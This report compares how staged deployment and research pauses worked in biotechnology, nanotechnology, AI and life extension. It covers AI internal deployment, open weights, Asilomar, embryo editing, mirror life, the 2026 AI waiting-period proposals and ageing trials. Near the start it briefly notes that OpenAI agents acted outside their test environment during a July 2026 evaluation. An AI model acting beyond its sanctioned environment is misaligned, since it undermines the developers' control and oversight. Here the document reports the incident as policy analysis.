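A developer has to run a model to test it, so some use inside the company always comes before public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term *internal deployment* for cases where only the organisation that developed a system can use it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, partly because an AI that does AI research can help build its successor. A company might even keep its best system to itself for as long as it is in use.

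Deploying an AI system only within a company limits the number of users, but not necessarily the exposure to harm. The system may have fewer safeguards than the public version, and it may work on the company's own code or help train the next model. The OpenAI agents that acted outside their test environment in July 2026 were being evaluated, not used by customers.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Most of the more than 20 existing and proposed laws they examined used "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use. Regulators of dangerous pathogens and new pesticides already restrict what developers can do before anything goes on sale. After the June recall, Anthropic promised to let government partners test its most advanced models before "broad release", but by then its own staff may have been using a model for weeks.

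### What nobody can recall

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. If a developer publishes the weights, users no longer need its servers, so the developer can't screen their requests or switch the model off. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can't delete other people's copies. Theft of the weights has much the same result.

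Publishing an AI model's weights resembles releasing a gene drive, because even one release can reach everywhere. It is somewhat less drastic, since weights don't copy themselves and the largest models need expensive hardware. Defenders can also repair some of the software that the model could attack. A developer who wants to publish weights can first offer the model on its own servers for a few months. That would reveal some common problems while the developer could still withdraw the model, but publishing the weights would still be permanent.

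One company's caution also doesn't prevent others from releasing similar technology carelessly. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

### A strong record only in medicine

Staged deployment easily passes the first test of transfer. The FDA organises drug development around it, and European law requires it for genetically modified organisms. AI companies now use the term to describe their own releases.

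Staged release has also changed many decisions. Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market, and Anthropic delayed the general release of a model as capable as Mythos by about two months. The halt in Burkina Faso is a weaker example, because it doesn't seem to have resulted from anything learned from the release.

The best evidence that staging changed an outcome comes from medicine. Monitoring after approval found that RotaShield caused bowel blockages, a harm the trials had missed. Giving it to every infant in the United States, where there are about 4 million births a year, would have caused up to 400 extra blockages annually, and its withdrawal prevented them. Oxitec's trials reduced mosquito numbers, but nobody has shown that releasing its mosquitoes in steps prevented any harm. In AI, Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public release. But Anthropic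 says that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used.

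## Did pauses on research hold, and what did they achieve?

Nobody can take back a gene drive or a published set of model weights, so the safest time to stop such a technology is before its first release. Scientists have called for pauses of this kind several times since 1974. The recombinant DNA pause of that year held for seven months. A later understanding about editing human embryos broke down when one researcher ignored it. Governments never adopted a proposed pause on nanotechnology.

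### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 biologists in California learned to insert a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which then copied it. John Morrow and colleagues soon did this with frog genes. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), the experiment attracted entrepreneurs but made scientists worry that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes could cross between species and escape. The usual host was *E. coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* calls perhaps the best-understood species in the world. It also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have settled there.

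In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT. In a letter that *Science* printed on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the dangers. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Most other gene splicing could continue.

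Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the pause was "universally observed". No law enforced it. Few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, and several leaders of the field had signed the letter calling for the pause. Scientists also knew the meeting was only months away, so they lost little by waiting.

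The claim that the pause held "universally" can only cover work that other scientists could see. At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Outsiders could not know whether its researchers heeded the letter.

### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The Scientist describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Most others preferred to match the precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and *biological containment*, meaning a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep postponing a few of the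 most dangerous experiments and to let the rest resume.

The seven months therefore produced an agreement but little new evidence about the danger. Most of the safety research came later. Roy Curtiss in Alabama engineered a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it could not get in the gut. Researchers at NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely or never became infected.

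The organisers had limited the agenda to accidents. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia gives the meeting's purpose as managing the risk that researchers would unintentionally create dangerous pathogens. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This kept the meeting short enough to reach a decision, but it meant that for decades no one was responsible for addressing deliberate misuse.

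The public had no say either. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and in the summer of 1976 the city council suspended such work at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents heard evidence for several months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. Their conclusion was close to the scientists' own, which suggests the organisers of Asilomar had less to fear from public participation than they may have thought.

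### Fifty years of NIH rules

NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into binding conditions for its grant recipients in June 1976, but companies could choose whether to follow them. Compliance was good but imperfect. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it.

NIH began loosening the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. The mouse experiments had been reassuring, no accident had occurred, and companies and universities wanted fewer restrictions. It also helped that the rules ranked experiments by danger, so NIH could move one kind of work down a level as evidence arrived and leave the others where they were.

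The current version still covers only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows how the August 2026 draft would change this:

- Natural pathogens and toxins would come under the rules, and modified plants would drop out.
- One member of a local biosafety committee could approve some low-risk work for the whole committee, which the present rules forbid.
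- Institutions would handle minor accidents themselves but would have to post every incident report on a public website.
- NIH would still have to approve a first request to use weaker containment for the more dangerous pathogens.

The scientists of 1974 singled out a new technique because they did not know which of its uses were dangerous. The draft would base oversight mainly on the hazard of the organism or toxin, regardless of how a researcher had made it.

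### Editing human embryos

Berg and another Asilomar organiser, David Baltimore, were among the scientists who in early 2015 discouraged any attempt to make genetically edited babies. Such edits are *heritable*, meaning the children would pass them on. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They encouraged laboratory research to continue. They set no end date or penalty, and gave nobody the job of deciding when society had agreed.

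He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins less than three years later, and a third edited child was born in 2019. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one tried to dissuade him, but there was no agreed place to report him.

Governments then did more to prevent heritable editing than the 2015 statement had. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no births followed. Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for heritable editing. A 2020 survey of national policies found about 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that explicitly allowed it.

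Some scientists still wanted a formal moratorium. In 2019 a group of 18, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed that countries voluntarily commit to one lasting perhaps five years. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Stronger commercial interest would make a voluntary pause harder to keep.

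### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg gave the name **unilateralist's curse** to a problem that He Jiankui soon illustrated. When any one of several laboratories can go ahead with an experiment alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if they all mean well. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each do an experiment that would cause more harm than good, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%.

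With five laboratories the risk falls to about 23%, and with 100 it rises above 99%. To keep the total risk at 5% with 20 laboratories, each could be wrong only about 0.26% of the time. Asking scientists to be a little more careful will therefore do little once a technique is widespread.

The three philosophers suggested that people in this position should defer to the group. If the 20 laboratories voted and followed the majority, the chance of wrongly going ahead would be about one in two billion, assuming their mistakes were independent. Real laboratories read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms, so a majority would be wrong more often than this figure implies, and one laboratory would be less likely to make a mistake alone.

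A rule that lets any one laboratory stop the others has the opposite fault. If the experiment is beneficial and each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%.

Time compares Berg's appeal with one from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the first attempt at secrecy failed.

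### The nanotechnology moratorium that governments refused

In 2002 and 2003, the Canadian campaign group ETC called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had studied their effects, but no government agreed. The Royal Society's 2004 inquiry recommended research and limits on exposure instead. Manufacturers were already selling products and many countries were funding research, and the people asking for the pause had no control over the sales or the funding.

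The campaigners also could not point to a clear case of harm. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and ETC renewed its call for a pause. Investigators then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. A narrower restriction did succeed in Britain. In 2008 the Soil Association barred manufactured nanoparticles from the organic products it certifies, which it could do alone because it controlled the label.

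The general pause never began, so no one can know whether governments would have used the time well. Their progress on safety data was slow without a pause, so it might also have been slow during one with no research budget or deadline.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules have a handedness. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A *mirror organism* would have them all reversed. No one has made one yet, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against doing so unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, much as a left hand does not fit a right-hand glove, and that natural viruses and predators could not control them. They thought that making a mirror organism was at least a decade away.

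Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had held a grant for work toward this and gave it up. Like Berg's colleagues, these scientists were asking for limits on their own research, which made them more persuasive than outsiders would have been.

The U.S. funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms, but the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research at all American institutions would require a new law.

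Scientists who disagree with the 2024 warning doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough food they could digest, and some think the danger is too remote to justify restrictions now. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so they might make long-lasting drugs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on mirror-image molecules. The scientists who issued the warning also want that research to continue.

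The practical disagreement is about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror-molecule drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. A ban on finished organisms would still allow researchers to build one. Stopping before the ribosome would be safer if the warning about mirror cells is right, but would needlessly sacrifice more medicines if it is wrong. A mirror cell is years away, so there is still time to test some of the disputed points, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules.

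### When bans succeed

Sandberg compared restrictions on technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons. No ban was completely effective, but Sandberg found that restrictions tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when the technology's use is obvious, when few people want it, or when decisions and enforcement are in one place. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, the rewards are high and many parties are involved.

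| Proposed pause | Who could break it | Demand | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of skilled laboratories | High, but a short delay cost little | Mostly research funders |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Low so far, possibly growing | Each country separately |
| Nanomaterials | Many manufacturers | High | Each country separately |
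| Mirror life | A few groups, after years of costly work | Low | Mostly research funders |

Mirror life looks like the easiest of the four to restrain. Heritable editing is harder because the tools are cheap, although starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires a clinic, and governments license clinics.

Restricting money has a mixed record. Since 2006, American law has barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, and Sandberg thinks this kept the online gambling market from growing, even though some people got round it. But when Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos in 1996, private funding continued and some states added their own. The prohibition on funding for mirror organisms also leaves other sources of money open, though this may not matter, mainly because demand is low.

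Sandberg also finds that stopping research is easier than stopping use, because researchers mostly work in the open and want grants and respect. When the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014, for example, the disputes were mainly about which projects to exempt.

### The AI pacing proposals of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading laboratory did. Three years later, AI company employees launched a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back an international effort, and they wanted tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying that the world currently lacks such tools.

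This was a milder request than Berg's. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. He writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that one of them, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time (Amodei, 2026). In his view, the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of safety research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

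On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. This would interrupt a loop in which companies immediately use each model to develop its successor. Amodei calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

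Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also postponed the start of pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the company had used the delay to move staff into security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is a definite use for the time, but fixing security flaws is different from learning to control a more capable model.

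#### Is the wait long enough?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, well short of Amodei's year or two, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

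The forecaster Eli Lifland reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, built the model that Gould and Bostock used, so the agreement between the two estimates adds little evidence.

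Lifland's calculation also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" abilities, so a company could avoid the wait by upgrading in many small steps unless the regulator added up the changes.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, since the necessary safety work may take many years, much longer than the American lead. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to a critical level of ability, in which case waits of 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days.

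#### Would anyone keep to it?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, the defector makes an honest mistake, so sharing information or taking a vote can help. A company that already agrees about the danger but fears losing its market needs assurance that its rivals have stopped too.

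That assurance is partly feasible under Sandberg's conditions. The largest training runs need huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make. But demand for AI is enormous, and several companies and at least two rival governments would have to agree. A waiting period is also harder to observe than a training run, since a company could secretly give its researchers the new model before the period ends. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees.

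David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would burden firms making many small custom models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reply in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. Sacks's objection applies least to the plan's waiting period, which covers only models that go well beyond the current best.

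Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when led by the company that is winning. Berg's group also wrote rules for its own field, but its members were asking for a delay that would make them lose their lead, whereas a limit on everybody's speed could help the leading AI company keep its position. That is a good reason for the law to set the wait and a regulator to enforce it, as Amodei proposes. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws 11 weeks after the September essay.

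### The pauses on the three tests

Biologists proposed pauses in their own field in 1974 and 2024, and AI developers are now debating one in theirs, so the idea of a moratorium meets the first test of transfer in both biotechnology and AI. In nanotechnology, the idea came mainly from campaigners outside the field.

It has also changed decisions. Researchers postponed experiments in 1974, and some scientists have given up plans to make mirror cells. Anthropic delayed a training run, though only the company itself has given an account of why.

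There is much less evidence about what the pauses achieved. The recombinant DNA pause probably prevented no epidemic, because the experiments turned out far safer than people had feared. The pause delayed research by a few months, and its main benefit was a set of rules that NIH could relax as it learned more. The restraint on heritable editing has probably spared some children from a risky procedure, since the tools are cheap and at least one other scientist wanted to try, but nobody can say how many. There is nothing to measure yet for mirror life or the AI waiting period.

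## Do these concepts fit life extension?

Biologists who call for a pause usually fear an organism that could spread to people who never agreed to the experiment. Any direct harm from a treatment for ageing would fall mainly on the people who take it. Critics also fear wider social harms. The rich might live far longer than the poor, rulers might hold power for longer, and new ideas might spread more slowly because their opponents retire later. A clinical trial could not reveal these social harms because they would appear only after much of a society had used the treatment for decades.

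### The case for restraint

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, accepted in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* that most people would want more healthy years. But it argued that a limited life gives people a reason to commit themselves, because someone who expects to live to 150 can always marry, have children or start serious work later. It also worried that if old people stayed vigorous, they would have little reason to give up their jobs and offices, and the young could spend decades waiting. The Council wanted public discussion and did not propose a ban.

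Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the Council, had made a more political argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that societies often change their minds because one generation replaces another, and that a country with no legal way to remove its ruler, such as Franco's Spain or Castro's Cuba, may have to wait for him to die. Fukuyama has also described life extension as a negative externality, which is economists' term for something like pollution that benefits the individual but harms society. If that is right, leaving the choice to individuals would lead to too much life extension.

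A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues provides some evidence about the turnover of ideas. It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After their deaths, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Leading scientists therefore seem to keep some newcomers out. But the effect is modest, and a university could get much of the same benefit by limiting how long anyone controls a laboratory or journal.

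### The case for haste

Bostrom answered the critics with a story, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon, which stands for ageing, demands thousands of people to eat every day. The kingdom builds a railway to deliver them on time, and its wise men say that being eaten gives life meaning. When engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, the king regrets every year of delay. Bostrom argued that people invented consolations when they could do nothing about ageing, and that these consolations now discourage them from trying to stop it. He added that if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than lived in Canada.

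The British researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that people could stay ahead of ageing indefinitely, without a complete cure, if treatments improved fast enough to add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. He called this *longevity escape velocity*. He took the social problems seriously but thought that future people should decide for themselves whether longer lives were worth those problems, and that people today would be making that decision for them by delaying the research.

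That reply works best against the Council's worry about meaning, because anyone who finds a long life empty can stop the treatment. It is weaker against Fukuyama's objection, because citizens cannot opt out of living under a ruler who does not age.

Whether access to life extension is unequal depends on the treatment. The richest 1% of American men already live about 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. Metformin, an old diabetes drug that costs a few cents a pill, might narrow that gap, while a gene therapy costing a million dollars a dose would widen it.

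### Why ageing is hard to test

Regulators usually assess a treatment for a specific disease, not for a natural process such as ageing. According to the Barshop Institute (2026), an ageing research centre in Texas, scientists have therefore had to run trials on one age-related disease at a time.

Measuring a drug's effect on lifespan itself would require an enormous trial. Suppose 3,000 people aged about 70 join a trial, half take the drug, and 2% of those on placebo die each year. After six years, about 170 of the 1,500 people on placebo will have died. A drug that cut deaths by a tenth would prevent about 17 deaths in the drug group, and chance often produces a gap that large.

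Researchers could measure a stand-in instead. *Epigenetic clocks*, for example, estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. But nobody has shown that turning back such a clock makes people live longer, and stand-ins have misled doctors before. Doctors used to give some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

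TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) is a proposed trial that tries to avoid both problems by counting diseases. *The TAME Trial*, a page from the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), describes a plan to follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions for six years. The researchers would test whether metformin delays heart disease, cancer, dementia and other chronic conditions. Because far more people fall ill than die in six years, the trial could detect a smaller effect. AFAR hopes the FDA would then accept ageing as an *indication*, a condition for which a company can get a drug approved.

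The FDA agreed to the idea in 2015, and funding has been the obstacle to the TAME trial since. Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022) quotes a cost of $30 million to $50 million, of which NIH had offered about $9 million. MedPath's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* gives a later estimate of $45 million to $70 million. No company will pay for the trial, because metformin is generic and a competitor could sell it as soon as the trial succeeded. AFAR still lists donors among its needs before the trial can start.

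Metformin may also be a poor choice. Supporters often cite a British study in which diabetics on metformin outlived people without diabetes, but *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls that study flawed. A large American testing programme also found no clear effect of metformin alone on mouse lifespan. AFAR chose the drug for its safety record and low price. Even a negative result would leave researchers with a tested design for the next candidate, which is a good argument for running the trial anyway.

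### A drug for dogs

Dogs age several times as fast as people, so researchers can measure their lifespans within a few years. Loyal, a San Francisco company, says it has enrolled 1,300 senior dogs at 70 veterinary clinics in a study of the drug LOY-002.

The FDA has a form of staged approval that suits such drugs. Under *expanded conditional approval*, a company can sell a drug while it finishes the effectiveness studies, provided it meets the full standards for safety and manufacturing and shows a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. Loyal says this route is for unmet needs where proving effectiveness takes long or complex studies. The approval lasts one year and the FDA can renew it up to four times, so the drug has to leave the market if the company hasn't proved it works within five years.

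By January 2026 the FDA had accepted two of the three sections it requires for LOY-002, those on effectiveness and safety (Loyal (2026)). Two other drugs, LOY-001 and LOY-003, are for large dogs, which die younger than small ones. Loyal expects conditional approval for both in 2027, though the November press release *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026) still described work on LOY-003 as early development.

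No similar route exists for people who want to slow their ageing. The FDA grants faster approval to some human drugs based on a stand-in measure, but only for serious diseases. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unproven drug, but a healthy 50-year-old has much more to lose and might take it for 40 years.

### Making old cells young again

Since 2006 biologists have been able to turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic cell by switching on four genes. *Partial reprogramming* uses some of those genes for a shorter time, so an old cell recovers youthful features but stays the same kind of cell. The main fear is that some cells will revert too far and become cancerous.

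In June, Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that Life Biosciences, a Boston company, had treated the first person in a trial of ER-100, which uses a harmless virus to carry three of the four genes into the nerve cells at the back of the eye. The company plans to treat up to 12 volunteers, who have glaucoma or a sudden form of optic nerve damage. Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* says that each person receives a single dose and that doctors may follow them for up to five years.

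The trial limits the risk from cancer in two ways. It treats the eye, where cancer is less likely to kill than in the liver, and the genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off. But this might not reverse the change in a cell that has already become cancerous.

By October three people had received the treatment. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. These results are encouraging but are very little evidence. If none of three people suffers a serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or 22% if none of 12 people does.

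Better vision would also not show that the cells were younger in any way that lengthens life. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it was proceeding "one age-related disease at a time". In practice, under the FDA's rules, a company tests its ageing treatment on a disease, so regulators never have to decide whether ageing is itself a disease.

An early accident could set back the whole field as well as harm the patient. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia in 1999, the whole field of gene therapy slowed down for years. Pete Williams, an eye researcher in Melbourne, welcomed the new trial but said that if it went catastrophically wrong, "it might screw us all in the future".

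### Montana and Próspera

Some supporters of life extension would rather skip the FDA's later trial phases. Federal law lets terminally ill patients try drugs that have passed only phase 1. In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement that the patient be dying, but Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* points out that its law gave clinics no formal way to provide the drugs. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) filled that gap by licensing "experimental treatment centers".

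A patient must have evaluated the approved alternatives and needs a recommendation from a health care provider. The patient doesn't need to have a disease, and the law also covers treatments for a "desired health outcome", which could be a longer life. A centre pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and must spend 2% of its net profits on access for Montana residents. Legislators in both parties had doubts, according to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025). The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a lobbying group that supported the bill, promised "rigorous oversight" (A4LI, 2025).

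The oversight is stricter than critics might expect. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), in force since 25 July, requires each centre to have a review board of at least five people with no financial interest in the centre, including a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. The board must approve every treatment and publish a yearly summary of results and serious harms. Centres must report each serious harm to the state within five days. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September.

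These rules should help the state notice a treatment that quickly injures people. They are much less likely to show whether a treatment works, because the centres don't have to compare their patients with similar untreated people. By the FDA's typical figures, only 8% to 10% of drugs that finish phase 1 get through phases 2 and 3, so customers in Montana may pay for many treatments that would have failed in those later phases.

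Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, writes many of its own regulations. Customers there have paid about $25,000 for injections of a gene meant to increase muscle, though no randomised trial has shown that it slows ageing. Honduras's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional, which Próspera disputes. MATR reports that Niklas Anzinger, who runs a community in Honduras with a gene therapy clinic, has brought a venture to Montana.

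Regulatory havens weaken a moratorium on life extension more than they weaken one on dangerous pathogens, because customers want the treatment and will travel for it. Life extension havens also endanger fewer bystanders. If a treatment affects only the person who buys it, a badly run haven is mainly a consumer protection problem.

### Healthy years before longer life

The closest thing to differential development in this field is the *longevity dividend*. In 2006 Jay Olshansky and three colleagues proposed that the US government spend $3 billion a year on slowing ageing, to delay all its diseases by about seven years. They chose seven because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every seven years, so a seven-year delay would roughly halve the risk at every age. They presented the goal as extra health, with longer life as a by-product.

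Funders have also put health before longer life. The US health research agency ARPA-H supports work on *health span*, the years people spend in good health. The biologist Steven Austad told the Barshop Institute that this was the right choice, partly because health is easier to measure, and that longer life would be "a fine side effect".

Unfortunately, medicine has so far added more years of life than healthy years, because doctors have become better at keeping sick people alive than at keeping them well. A 2024 study of 183 countries by Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic found that people spent an average of 9.6 years in poor health, up from 8.5 in 2000. But treatments for deafness, arthritis or glaucoma can add healthy years without adding many years of life.

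Slowing ageing itself would probably give people both more healthy years and longer lives, since the same changes in the body lead to illness and death. A funder therefore could not add the healthy years first and delay the longer lives until society was ready.

Putting health first also does little about the social harms. Fukuyama feared both a society of frail old people in nursing homes and one of vigorous old people who never step aside, and a treatment that prevents the first makes the second more likely. The protections against the second are political, such as term limits and later pension ages. In 2013 Dana Goldman and colleagues estimated that delayed ageing would be worth about $7.1 trillion to the United States over 50 years, but would also raise spending on public pensions and health care unless the government raised the eligibility age. Congress could raise that age before any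 drug works.

### Drugs people already take

Rapamycin, a transplant drug, comes close to a capability overhang, in which every input but one is already in place. The missing input is proof that it extends life in people. Factories already make the drug, and doctors may legally prescribe it for any purpose. In 2009, three American laboratories found that it lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment started late in life. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

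Some adults already take rapamycin in the hope of staying healthy. In 2023 Matt Kaeberlein and colleagues surveyed 333 of them. Many reported feeling better, and mouth ulcers were more common among users than non-users. But people who pay for an unproven drug tend to be health-conscious and hopeful, so a survey cannot separate the drug's effects from the effects of those traits.

Trials have given mixed results. In 2014 Joan Mannick and colleagues found that a related drug improved older people's response to a flu vaccine by about 20%. In 2019 another drug of this type failed to reduce respiratory illness in a large trial. In a year-long trial published in 2025, weekly rapamycin did not reduce deep belly fat, the main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle.

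If a trial of rapamycin succeeded, use could grow within months, because doctors and pharmacies would need nothing new. The benefit would spread quickly, but so would any slow harm that the trial had missed. Doctors could reduce this risk by enrolling current users in a registry that records their doses, illnesses and deaths. A registry cannot prove that rapamycin works, but it could reveal a large danger before millions of people start taking it.

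### How long would rulers stay?

Most autocrats don't die in office. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Other members of the regime removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2014. Natural death therefore accounts for at most about one exit in five. The true share is lower because these counts leave out rulers who left through elections, term limits or agreed handovers.

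Suppose an average autocrat has a 10% chance of leaving office each year, 8% from politics and 2% from natural death. The average stay is then ten years. If delaying ageing by seven years halved the risk of natural death, the average stay would rise to about 11 years, and if natural death disappeared, it would rise to 12.5 years.

The most worrying cases are rulers whose risk of removal is below average. A ruler who faces an 8% yearly risk has a 1.5% chance of staying in power for 50 years. One who has crushed all rivals and faces only a 2% risk has a 36% chance. Life extension would matter most for this second kind of ruler, because today it is mainly old age that ends their rule.

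But a ruler's death seldom ends the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of their cases, and North Korea has passed from father to son twice. Yet when Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office naturally or by accident, they found that economic growth often changed markedly afterwards in autocracies, for better or worse, but not in democracies. If rulers lived longer, some countries would therefore lose one of their few chances to change direction.

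The risk that dictators would rule longer is real, but it is a weak reason to withhold treatment from eight billion people. A dictator could probably get the drug even if it were banned. Rules about leaving office also address the problem directly, and countries that have them need not wait for a leader to die.

### What does a day of delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. De Grey has attributed roughly two-thirds of deaths to ageing, meaning causes that rarely kill young adults. That gives about 113,000 deaths a day, or 41 million a year.

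The figure is the number of deaths caused by delay only if the treatment stops ageing completely, works at once and reaches everyone. A more realistic treatment might halve the death rate from ageing and reach a fifth of the people who need it. A year's delay would then lead to about 4 million deaths that the treatment would only have postponed.

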